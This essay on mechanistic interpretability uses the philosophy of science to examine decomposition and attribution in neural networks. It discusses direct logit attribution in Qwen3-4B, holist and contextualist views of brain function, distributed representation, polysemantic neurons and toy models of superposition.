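In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) used it on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. Each prompt contained twelve short sentences, each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar" according to its class (pleasant or unpleasant, for example), and then a new sentence for the model to label. They measured the model's preference for the correct label as a margin in nats, a logarithmic unit (2 nats is a factor of about seven in probability). The average margin was 0.68. Attention heads in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and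 the late MLPs contributed −0.11. On individual prompts, the sum of all the components' contributions differed from the model's actual margin by an average of 0.045 nats.

If ρ is fixed and the components' outputs are taken as given, these contributions meet all four of Wimsatt's conditions. They can be added in any order and grouped by layer or by type, and leaving one out changes the total by exactly the size of its contribution. But a transformer also does a great deal of computation before this final addition, and Wimsatt remarks that even a machine built only to do sums would not be a mere aggregate.

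### The shared scale

The number ρ depends on every component. Suppose that the stream has only two coordinates and the score is the first coordinate divided by ρ. One component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4), ρ is about 3.54 and the score is 3/3.54, or 0.85. Attribution assigns all of this score to the first component and none to the second. Yet removing the second component lowers ρ to 2.12 and raises the score to 1.41, so the second component was reducing the score even though attribution gave it a contribution of zero.

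Attribution can also credit a component that doesn't change the score. If a third component adds (3, 4) to the same stream, it doubles both the stream and ρ, so the score stays at 0.85, but attribution assigns half of it to the new component.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) found a sizeable effect of this kind in VideoMamba, a non-transformer video classifier that also has a residual stream and a final normalisation. Contributions measured along the classifier's weights added up exactly to the score for a class, but 32 to 44 per cent of the direction defined by those weights was a component that does not affect the score, because moving along it only changes the stream's length.

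One remedy is to remove the normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) did this for every size of GPT-2, an older family of language models, by training the models further. The largest model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.03. Direct logit attribution then gave each component's exact direct effect without holding the normalisation scale fixed. But removing normalisation did not significantly improve *attribution patching*, a method that uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find, probably because patching also measures effects that pass through later layers, which are not linear even without normalisation.

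### What the earlier components wrote

A *direct* effect reaches the output without passing through another component. In a residual stream it can skip many layers, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out. Most components also affect the output indirectly, through later components that read the stream, and direct logit attribution omits these effects.

Two imaginary models show how much this can matter. In both, component A comes before component B, and the input token contributes 1 to the score. In the relay model, A writes 3 units in a direction that doesn't affect the score, and B reads them and writes 3 units in the direction that does. In the erasure model, A writes 3 units in the direction that affects the score, and B reads them and writes −3 in the same direction.

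| | credit to input | credit to A | credit to B | score | score without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Erasure | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The credits add up exactly in both models. In the relay, A gets no credit, although three quarters of the score depends on it. In the erasure model, A gets a credit of 3, although removing it would change nothing because B would then have nothing to erase.

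Both patterns occur in trained transformers. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer language model in which later components remove the output of a first-layer attention head, which makes direct logit attribution misleading.

In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found a group of heads, which they call readers, that attend to the labels in the prompt and collect the ones that match the new sentence. Most of the answer's direct credit goes to heads in the last six layers, several of which read what the readers collected. To measure how much the later heads depend on the readers, the researchers made a second version of each prompt with one sentence replaced by a sentence of the other class. On one set of prompts, this lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Copying just the outputs of twenty readers from the altered run into the original run lowered it by 1.08. When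 the researchers repeated the copying but held the inputs to all the attention heads and MLPs in the last six layers at their original values, so that those layers could not respond, the margin fell by only 0.39. Nearly two thirds of the readers' influence therefore passed through later components, and direct attribution would credit it to those components.

The amount of relaying differs between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late layers fixed did not reduce the readers' effect, so direct attribution should be a better guide to the readers' importance there than in Qwen.

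Gao and Gao also tested something close to Wimsatt's conditions on swapping and number by amplifying a few readers to see whether they could replace the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats. If outputs simply added up, multiplying the same output by eight should have raised the margin by about seven times as much, but the margin fell by 0.56 nats. Disabling the other seventeen readers cut the margin by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that loss. The readers are therefore not interchangeable, and Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen carry information that these three lack.

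### Forgotten conditions

Researchers find special conditions under which a system behaves almost aggregatively, and later forget that the conditions were special. Wimsatt regards this bias as among the most systematic in science. Researchers have good reasons to look for such conditions, since an aggregative description needs fewer variables and yields simpler laws. But the parts it describes then come to look like the natural ones, and people start to say that the whole is "nothing but" those parts. For example, genes may well contribute additively to the pigment in an eye, but only in an animal whose other genes have already built the eye.

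The form of an equation may not show whether a property meets the conditions for aggregativity. Levins had two formulas for the fitness of an organism that meets several environments. Suppose it spends half its time where its fitness is 1 and half where its fitness is 0.25. One formula takes the ordinary average, which is 0.625. The other raises each fitness to the power of its share of the time and multiplies the results, which gives 0.5. Both look aggregative, and neither includes the order of the environments. But the average applies when the environments alternate so quickly that the organism experiences a blend, while the product applies when it must survive long stretches of each in turn. If order made no difference, rearranging the environments could turn one case into the other without changing fitness, so the two formulas would have to agree. Wimsatt concludes that one has to examine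 how an equation was derived before calling the property aggregative.

The equation for direct logit attribution holds only if the scale and everything the components wrote are fixed. Papers usually mention the condition on scale. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes the final stream as a sum "ignoring layer normalization", and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) says that logit differences correspond to directions in the stream "up to layer norm". Wimsatt treats such phrases as warnings that someone has approximated a non-linear relationship by a linear one. The approximation can be very good. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which holds the scale fixed, the summed contributions came within 0.04 of a true difference of 4.31 logits.

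The second condition is easier to overlook, because checking the total cannot show whether it holds. In the relay and erasure models, the credits add up perfectly whatever A does to B. Gao and Gao therefore call their decomposition an accounting identity and use other experiments to test their explanation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score the quality of text, checks that the contributions add up to the model's score to the last digit the computer keeps, but still describes attribution as "purely observational".

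Methods that replace the fixed scale with a gradient, the local slope of the score, also require the change to be small. Wimsatt compares ignoring this kind of condition to concluding that every smooth curve is a straight line because it looks straight close up. In VideoMamba the changes are large. A typical block moves the residual stream by 24 per cent of its length, and the first block by 97 per cent. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the slope over the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. They still describe a token's score as an estimate, because the method ignores how later blocks transform what earlier blocks added.

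If each component contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, removing one would lower the score by that amount. Gao and Gao tested this on the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions in Qwen3-4B. They predicted that disabling all seven would reduce the margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5. The margin fell by 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. That interval includes both the predicted range and no effect, and Gao and Gao count the result as weak support for their prediction.

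## Does strong interaction between parts defeat decomposition?

The attention heads in Qwen3-4B affect one another, so their contributions do not simply add up. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that when parts interact strongly enough, no division into parts can explain what the system does, and scientists need a different kind of explanation. Their opponents call them *holists*. Most of their examples come from the brain, but the argument would apply equally to an artificial neural network.

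### The holist argument

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, responded to articles claiming that biology has no viable alternative to mechanistic explanation. The argument that they and other holists make has roughly these steps:

1. A mechanistic explanation has to decompose a system and localise operations in its parts.
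2. To decompose a system is to find parts whose functions a scientist can specify with little reference to the rest.
3. In some systems, what a part does depends on its context, on its continuing interactions with other parts, and on the structure of the whole network.
4. Scientists therefore cannot decompose these systems or explain them mechanistically.
5. Scientists do explain some of them, using equations for how the whole changes over time or measures of network structure. So some good explanations are not mechanistic.

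In *Getting over Atomism* (2021), a reply to holists, Burnston says that they often leave the requirement of "little reference to the rest" unstated. He lists three properties that they cite against decomposition. A part has *context sensitivity* if events outside it can change its function. It shows *interactive dynamics* if its function depends on the timing of its interactions with other parts, and *network dependence* if its function depends on the pattern of connections in the whole system. Silberstein and Chemero find all three in the brain. They think that dynamical and network models, rather than decomposition, explain cognitive capacities and disorders such as schizophrenia and autism.

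Holists accept that brains have parts and that scientists can describe cell types or firing patterns separately. They also accept that decomposition works for systems with few components or simple interactions. But they claim that it fails for system behaviours that involve complex interaction.

*Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a follow-up to the 2013 paper, argues that if mechanists require explanations to use localisation and decomposition, their account is false of many biological systems. They could drop that requirement, but the paper argues that "mechanistic" may then come to mean little more than "causal", because mechanistic explanations were supposed to be distinctive in explaining a whole by what it is made of.

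### Explaining a system by its network structure

In *Network representation and complex systems*, Rathkopf (2015) describes an alternative to decomposition. He defines a network as a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). The nodes might represent computers, people or proteins. The path length between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, and the *characteristic path length* is the average over all pairs. The *clustering coefficient* is the probability that two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other.

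Rathkopf compares 25 nodes in a square grid with 25 nodes in a star, where one central node connects to all the rest. The grid has 40 edges and a characteristic path length (the average number of steps a message takes between two nodes) of about 3.3. The star has only 24 edges, but its characteristic path length is 1.92. The nodes are the same in both networks, so the difference comes entirely from how they are connected.

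His main example is a model of infectious disease that Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published in 1998. They started with a ring in which each person has contact only with the nearest few others, then redirected some contacts to people chosen at random. In a ring of 1,000 people with ten contacts each, the clustering coefficient is two thirds and the characteristic path length is about 50. If all contacts are random, the path length is only about 3, but almost no clustering remains. Watts and Strogatz found that redirecting a very small fraction of contacts drastically shortens the paths while clustering stays close to its maximum. They called this the small-world property. In their simulations, even a few redirected contacts allowed a much less infectious disease to reach half the population.

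No individual has a characteristic path length, and the explanation includes nothing about what any particular person does. Rathkopf thinks that variables like this are especially useful for systems that scientists cannot decompose, because they condense information about how the parts are connected. Without them, a scientist would have to consider an unmanageable number of combinations of the parts' states.

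Decomposition still works for the disease model, however. Every person in the simulation follows the same simple rules for catching the disease from a contact and recovering from it. A researcher could learn these rules by studying two people, add a map of everyone's contacts, and calculate the course of an epidemic. By Levins's test, the population is a composed system. The network variables are useful because they summarise the map, and would be just as useful if every part were easy to study alone.

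### Atomism and contextualism

Burnston agrees with the holists that strong interaction often makes it impossible to specify a part's function without reference to the system. But he thinks this refutes only *atomism*, which combines two claims:

- A scientist can specify the function of a part with limited reference to the system it belongs to.
- The functions of the parts explain the properties of the system, and explanation runs only in that direction.

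Atomism is a version of the claim that we can understand a whole by studying its parts in isolation. It accepts that parts need suitable conditions to work. A muscle fibre, for example, moves a hand only if it receives a signal and there is a hand to move. On this view, a change in these conditions may stop a part from working but should not change its function. Atomists therefore expect each part to have one function, or very few. This would make theorising much easier, since all of a system's flexibility would have to come from recombining parts whose functions never change.

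*Contextualism*, Burnston's alternative, allows a part to have different functions in different contexts. On this view, the brain is decomposable if scientists can say what function an area performs within a given context, and if areas differ in how their functions vary between contexts.

Burnston's example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists have usually described as representing motion. Its cells also respond to depth, and these responses predict how an animal will judge an object's distance. Electrically stimulating the area can alter that judgement. Atomists often deal with such findings by dividing an area into smaller ones, each with its own function, but 94 per cent of MT cells respond to both motion and depth. They could also give the area a broader function, such as "processing visual information", but that would describe many other areas just as well.

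### One group of cells, several functions

If the same cells can do several jobs, something must determine which job they do at a given moment. Burnston's answer is *multiplexing*, which is similar to how radio stations broadcast at the same time on different frequencies. Groups of neurons produce rhythmic background electrical activity called the *local field potential*, with components ranging from about 1 cycle per second to more than 30. A cell's firing can carry different information depending on how it lines up with these rhythms.

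Suppose a cell fires ten times a second whether an animal sees a light object or a dark one. The firing rate doesn't distinguish the two objects, but the timing does if the cell fires at the peaks of the background rhythm for dark objects and at the troughs for light ones. Other cells that are receptive only at the peaks would then respond to dark objects and not to light ones.

Canolty and colleagues (2012) found a case of this in the motor cortex of monkeys. In one task the monkeys reached for a target, and in the other they moved a computer cursor by controlling the activity of the same brain cells, which an implanted electrode recorded. The relation between a cell's firing and the beta rhythm (12 to 30 cycles per second) differed between the tasks, and each task's pattern returned when the monkeys repeated that task. So the cells' function changed with context and depended on a continuing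 interaction, yet researchers could still say what the cells were contributing to in each task.

Brain areas that interact can still have separate roles. Siegel and colleagues (2011) asked people to report the direction of a movement that was hard to see. Between the stimulus and the response, beta rhythms in the frontal and parietal areas became more synchronised. The strength of this synchrony predicted whether a person would be right, but not which direction they would choose. The researchers concluded that these areas keep the evidence available and link it to motor commands, while other areas detect the movement or prepare the response.

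The experiments that bear most directly on Rathkopf's argument measured network variables in the human brain. People drove a virtual friend between shops in a virtual neighbourhood, then answered questions about the distances between shops or the order in which they had visited them. Watrous and colleagues found that areas in the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes synchronised for both kinds of question, but at 1 to 4 cycles per second for distance and 7 to 10 for order. They also measured how many other areas each area was connected to, and how many of the shortest paths between other areas passed through it. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, had the highest values in both tasks. Frontal areas had higher values for questions about order, and parietal areas for questions about distance. Watrous and Ekstrom used these results to propose a division of labour in which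 the medial temporal lobe coordinates the rhythm and areas of the cortex reactivate particular memories.

These examples show that a system's complexity doesn't imply that decomposition fails. They are weaker evidence that the researchers assigned the right functions. As Burnston acknowledges, the experiments are mostly correlational, so a rhythm might accompany a function without helping to produce it. Some causal evidence comes from Spellman and colleagues (2015), who impaired mice's ability to form memories by interrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex.

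### The Watt governor and dynamic mechanistic explanation

Decades earlier, Bechtel had defended decomposition against the philosopher Timothy van Gelder, who argued in 1995 that the mind might work like Watt's governor. Van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer program that measures an engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed and calculates how far to adjust the steam valve. A separate component of the program could perform each operation. No part of Watt's governor compares or calculates anything, and van Gelder took it as an example of a system that does not divide its task this way.

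Bechtel replies that the governor does have parts with distinct tasks, although they don't match the steps of the program. The angle of the arms, for example, carries information about the engine's speed in a form that the linkage can use to move the valve. An engineer explaining why the governor needs arms would have to mention this. A system may therefore have working parts even when researchers can't find one for each step of a task analysis, because the analysis may be wrong. Bechtel thinks that brain researchers should likewise find out what the brain's parts do before assuming that those parts match the steps a psychologist or linguist would divide a task into.

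A list of the governor's parts is not enough to predict its behaviour, however. Let x be the difference between the engine's speed and the target, and let a be the displacement of the arms from their normal position, on the same scale. Suppose that the arms take a time τ to respond, and that the valve corrects the speed at a rate proportional to their displacement:

dx/dt = −ka, da/dt = (x − a)/τ

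An engineer can measure k and τ separately. Suppose τ is 1 and the speed starts at 10 revolutions per minute above the target, with the arms in their normal position. If k is 0.2, the speed returns smoothly to the target. If k is 2, the speed falls to about 3 revolutions per minute below the target, then swings above and below it before settling. The swings occur whenever 4kτ is greater than 1, so whether they happen depends on both k and τ.

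Bechtel and Abrahamsen later developed *dynamic mechanistic explanation*, which combines an account of a system's parts with a mathematical model of how they affect one another over time. They use it to explain circadian rhythms, the roughly daily cycles of living things. Researchers take the mechanism apart, "recompose" it in a model, and consider how it interacts with its environment. In the model, the rate at which one part changes depends on the states of others. Levy and Bechtel go further and allow mechanisms to overlap, gain or lose parts, and exist only briefly.

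A holist would be exaggerating to object that the equations now fully explain the governor's behaviour, because k and τ describe identifiable parts. An engineer who wanted to stop the swings could adjust the linkage to make k smaller, or fit arms that respond faster. The objection would be much more serious if the equations had variables only for the whole system and did not show which part to change.

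### How many contexts are too many?

In a 2012 version of their paper, Silberstein and Chemero claimed that some explanations in neuroscience violate decomposition and localisation "on any non-trivial construal" of these terms. They could therefore accept everything contextualists say about MT and reply that contextualism is trivial. If every change in what a part does counts as a new context, no discovery could refute contextualism, and a list of the part's functions would not help predict what it will do.

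A system of ten parts, each either on or off, shows how this could happen. If each part has one function in each of three contexts, 30 descriptions cover the whole system. If a part's function changes with every combination of the other nine parts' states, each part has 2⁹ = 512 contexts, and the system needs 5,120 descriptions. Each description has to give the part's next state both when it is on and when it is off, which makes 10,240 entries. These would be the same entries, in a different order, as in a plain table of what all ten parts do next from each of the system's 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states.

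Contextualism is therefore informative only if there are far fewer contexts than states and researchers can recognise a context without first checking what the part is doing. Burnston gives a similar answer to the worry that contextualism leaves only a "hodgepodge" of single cases. He wants researchers to find out which changes of context alter a part's function and which do not. For example, MT represents depth whether or not an object is moving, so one description covers both cases.

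Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love (2011) raised another difficulty for philosophers who try to save reductive explanation by counting the relevant context as part of the mechanism. The mechanism may have to keep growing, because whatever produced the context has its own causes. Burnston accepts that some systems might be so integrated that nobody could separate a mechanism from its surroundings, and says that experiments have to settle whether a particular system is like this. He suggests that in the brain, periods of weak beta rhythm might reset the system between tasks, or a set of highly connected areas might select which network becomes active, but he presents both ideas as needing more work.

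So the holist argument is not valid in general, but its conclusion may still be true of some systems. Burnston does not claim to have shown that every system is decomposable.

### Studying neural networks as organisms

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers should study them the way biologists study organisms. A network's designers choose its number of layers and its training procedure, but training produces the organisation that explains its behaviour. Kästner and Crook recommend discovering this organisation through decomposition, localisation and systematic experiments. They contrast this with the more common "divide-and-conquer" approach, in which researchers provide separate methods for separate purposes. One such method, LIME, shows which features of an input mattered most for a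 particular decision, but not how the network works as a whole.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, illustrates the difference. When someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Pointing out that the label influenced the result does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the model's internal organisation found neurons that respond to both images and text. Kästner and Crook say this discovery made it easy to explain the mistake and predict how CLIP would respond to other labels.

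The "holistic" explanations they are looking for describe how a whole network is organised, but they expect to reach them by decomposition. Their main example is a set of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers worked out how neurons in earlier layers contributed to these detectors, then set the weights of another network by hand to work the same way. The handmade detectors responded to test images in much the same way as the originals. This is good evidence for the proposed explanation, because a seriously mistaken one would probably have led to different responses. However, the explanation covers only a small part of the classifier.

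Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that neural networks cannot be decomposed. They agree that functions may not match individual neurons or layers, and they expect some parts to be distributed patterns. But they regard decomposability as a matter of degree and say that only a serious attempt to decompose a network can show how decomposable it is. They are more optimistic about decomposing networks than brains, partly because researchers know all of a network's weights and can carry out any experiment on it with complete precision.

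Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, makes a similar proposal and considers the objection that a neural network may seem too abstract to be a genuine mechanism, which does not arise for organisms. Some philosophers hold that a complete mechanistic explanation must specify all the causally relevant parts and operations, including physical ones. But a neural network is usually a mathematical structure that a computer simulates by operating on arrays of numbers, and its neurons do not correspond to individual physical components.

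Rabiza answers that an explanation can omit physical details and still be a "mechanism sketch". Many kinds of hardware can run the same network, but all of them must distinguish the relevant values and process them correctly, so the abstract description still constrains the physical system. He also argues that functions can define the parts of a mechanism. For example, a Turing machine, an imaginary computer, has a tape that stores symbols and a device that moves along the tape to read and write them. These parts explain what the machine computes even if nobody builds one.

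His answers make it reasonable to treat a neural network as a mechanism, but they do not settle whether anyone can decompose it, because a network could have genuine parts whose functions all depended on one another. Rabiza concedes that complex networks may resemble the non-decomposable systems Rathkopf discusses, and that researchers may be able to explain only small subsystems. The curve detectors, for example, are in the fifth convolutional layer of a 22-layer network. He suggests that network science may offer an alternative where decomposition fails.

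Path length and clustering would be of little use in their simplest form. If every neuron connects to all the neurons in the next layer and there are no other connections, the path length between two neurons depends only on which layers they are in. The clustering coefficient is zero, because no three neurons form a triangle. Ordinary training changes the weights but not which neurons are connected, so it changes neither measure. A useful network variable would have to reflect the weights or which neurons are active together, as the variables in the memory experiments reflected which brain areas were active together.

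### What each view predicts about a trained model

Atomists, contextualists and holists can disagree even about one neuron whose weights they all know. Let x₁, x₂ and c each be 0 or 1, and let

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + c − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | h when c = 0 | h when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When c is 0, the neuron responds only if x₁ and x₂ are both on. When c is 1, it responds if at least one of them is on. A contextualist would say that the neuron has two functions and that c determines which one it performs. An atomist would say that it has a single function, to compute how far the number of active inputs exceeds one. The atomist's description is correct, and every neuron has a description of this kind because its formula stays the same in every context. But for a neuron with thousands of inputs and unequal weights, the description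 might be just a list of the weights. A holist would point out that in a larger network c would come from other neurons, whose functions might depend on the rest of the network.

An atomist would expect the parts of a trained language model to do the same thing in a poem, a contract and a computer program. A list of the parts' functions and connections should then be enough to predict how the model will handle an unfamiliar kind of text. A contextualist would expect some parts to change function between languages or tasks, but to regain their earlier function when the context returns, as happened in the monkeys' motor cortex. A holist would expect to keep finding new functions for the same part as the range of texts grew, and would look for variables describing the whole network that predict its behaviour better than the functions of its parts do.

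Researchers could test contextualism against holism by counting the functions a part performs. Suppose that 1,000 texts reveal four functions, and that 10,000 texts reveal only the same four. This would support contextualism, especially if researchers could predict from the text alone which function the part would perform. If the 10,000 texts instead revealed 40 functions, the list would be growing as fast as the data, and researchers would have little reason to expect it to cover the next text.

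## Why are single neurons rarely the right parts?

Researchers have to choose a network's parts before they can count each part's functions. Neurons are the obvious choice because the program that runs the network already lists them. But the connectionists of the 1980s did not expect a single unit to stand for a word or a face. Bechtel and Richardson used these connectionists' networks as examples of systems that resist functional decomposition.

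### Distributed representation

In a *local* representation, each item has a unit of its own. In a *distributed* representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. Suppose that a network represents four animals with four units:

| | swims | has fur | lays eggs | flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| platypus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
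| duck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The otter is represented by the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), not by any single unit. If the unit for fur fails, the patterns for the otter, the platypus and the bat all change, but the four animals still have four different patterns. Similarly, brain damage often makes a behaviour decline gradually instead of abolishing it. Flusberg and McClelland (2014) argue in *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind* that connectionist models reproduce this naturally because their information is distributed. Many learned associations can also depend on the same connection weights, so no single weight stands for anything in the world.

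In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) called the activities of individual units "subsymbols". A traditional theory of the mind has one symbol for an otter, while a connectionist model typically has many subsymbols. Smolensky thought these subsymbols correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, so a unit might have a definite meaning that nobody has a word for.

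Distributed representation does not by itself make neurons hard to interpret. No single unit in the table represents an otter, but each unit has a plain meaning, such as fur. Barez and colleagues credit Geoffrey Hinton with showing in 1986 that a network can learn a distributed representation in which neurons encode interpretable features.

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the behaviour associated with each of those things. Polysemanticity is different from being part of a *dense* representation, in which a large share of the units are active at once. A neuron that responded only to violins and tax law would be polysemantic even though it was inactive on almost every input. A neuron that responded to any text in the Latin alphabet would be active on every page of an English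 novel but have only one meaning.

Whether two things are unrelated is partly a human judgement. A neuron that responds to violins and canoes may seem to have two meanings until someone notices that both are made of curved, varnished wood. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that people have no natural way to describe. Some neurons may therefore look polysemantic only because the observer lacks the right category.

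### Neurons, heads and layers as parts

Early research on trained networks often treated the neuron as the natural part. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this work followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system.

This worked well in some networks. Barez and colleagues describe how Zeiler and Fergus (2014) visualised what AlexNet, an image classifier, had learned. Its early layers detected edges, and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Researchers who inspected recurrent networks, an older type of language model, found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had designed the networks to develop such neurons.

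The curve detectors in InceptionV1, which researchers rebuilt by hand, are the best case for treating single neurons as the right parts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that many neurons in the early layers of this classifier clearly correspond to features. The function of each of these neurons has a bounded location that anyone can find in the program's list of units.

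Elhage and colleagues add that such clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have found polysemantic neurons in both artificial networks and brains, and conclude that networks do not naturally divide into the components of their architecture.

Attention heads are no better as parts than neurons, because individual heads can also be polysemantic and a representation may extend over several heads. Researchers have also found that a head's attention pattern, which shows how strongly it draws on each token, can be misleading about what the head does. Heads can still be useful as rough parts, as Gao and Gao's reader heads in Qwen3-4B were, but their function belonged to a group of twenty heads rather than to any single one.

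Whole layers are too coarse a unit, judging by the editing and intervention experiments that Sharkey and colleagues cite. Some studies also suggest that a language model's representations can span several layers. A single layer may therefore have several functions and contain only part of what contributes to each.

Some evidence supports treating neurons as the right parts. Each MLP block in a transformer expands the residual stream into a much larger set of neurons before compressing it again. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found this expanded layer represents information in a more interpretable form. The case against using neurons as parts is therefore stronger for some layers and models than for others.

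#### Why any neurons should be clean

An MLP applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special in a way that the coordinates of the residual stream are not. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a *privileged basis*.

In the layer that stores a + b in one neuron and a − b in the other, a = 1 and b = 3 give activations of (4, −2). In the residual stream, a later component could recover a and b exactly by taking half the sum and half the difference of these activations. But a ReLU would change the −2 to zero, and the same calculation would then give 2 for both a and b. If a and b were stored in separate neurons and neither was negative, the ReLU would leave them unchanged.

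Training therefore tends to align features with neurons when a ReLU follows. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this tendency competes with a tendency to represent more features than the network has neurons.

### More features than neurons

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation in which features share dimensions by overlapping. The animal example is distributed but not in superposition, because it has as many units as properties, four of each.

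Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data to show that superposition can happen. They chose the features themselves, so they could check exactly how the networks represented each one.

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies this list by a table of weights W to get a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx. It then tries to rebuild the original list from h:

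x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points along each of these directions. The constants b shift the results up or down, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger penalty for errors on features the researchers designated as more important.

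In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always represented the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. It did the same with the ReLU when every feature was always active. But as the features became sparser, the network with the ReLU began to represent more than five of them by letting their directions overlap. It started with the less important features, pairing them in opposite directions. At higher sparsity it used other arrangements, and the most important features began to share dimensions as well.

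#### When sharing pays

Representing an additional feature reduces one source of error but creates another, called *interference*, because an active feature changes the readouts of features that overlap with it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out this trade-off for two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

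A dedicated code stores only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second. It is wrong whenever the second feature is present, so its average squared error is p. A shared code stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. One ReLU reads positive values and another reads negative ones, so each feature is recovered exactly when it occurs alone. When both are present, they cancel to zero and the network misses both, so the average squared error is 2p².

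If each feature is present in 10 per cent of the inputs, the dedicated code has an error of 0.1 and the shared code 0.02. At 60 per cent, the errors are 0.6 and 0.72. The two codes are equally good at 50 per cent. The shared code needs the ReLU because its best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The second feature could end up ignored, in superposition with the first, or with the dimension to itself, and the change between these outcomes was abrupt. They also calculated the error of each arrangement directly and found definite points at which a different arrangement has the lowest error, so a small change in the data can completely alter the best arrangement.

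### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example with a visible geometry has three features and two neurons. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is −0.5 for every pair. The network adds up the directions of the active features, then measures how far the sum points along each direction. In this example the constants b are zero.

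| Active features | Readouts before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the network recovers the input exactly. When two are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's readout by 0.5, to half of what it should be. If their strengths are unequal, the weaker one can disappear. With strengths of 1 and 0.4, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU sets the last two to zero.

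If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading the layer could then distinguish this input from an empty one. When only two are active, the layer still contains the information needed to recover them. Someone who knew that at least one feature was off could subtract the lowest readout from all three and divide by 1.5, which would turn 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into the correct values of 1, 1 and 0. So a simple readout can fail to recover a feature even though the layer represents it.

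With the simple readout, recovery depends on how often features occur together. If features are active independently and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that activate any feature activate more than one. If each is active on 30 per cent, about a third do.

Each overlap can be much smaller in larger layers. Shi and colleagues give a mathematical lower limit on the total overlap between directions. For a million features in 1,000 dimensions, it implies a typical overlap of at least 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. If a layer came close to this limit and the overlaps had random signs, ten other active features would typically change a readout by about 0.1. But the width a layer needs still depends heavily on how many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a single fixed linear readout needs a width that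 grows almost with the square of this number. For a method that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations, the width only needs to grow roughly in proportion to it.

### What superposition does to localisation

Neither neuron in the triangle responds to only one feature. The first neuron has an activation of 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. The second neuron has an activation of 0 for the first feature, and 0.87 and −0.87 for the other two.

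Ablating a neuron therefore damages several features in different ways. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the first feature and, when the second or third occurs alone, reduces its readout from 1 to 0.75. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves the first feature intact but makes the second and third indistinguishable, because both readouts are 0.25 whichever of the two is active. A researcher with only these results would have trouble saying what either neuron was for.

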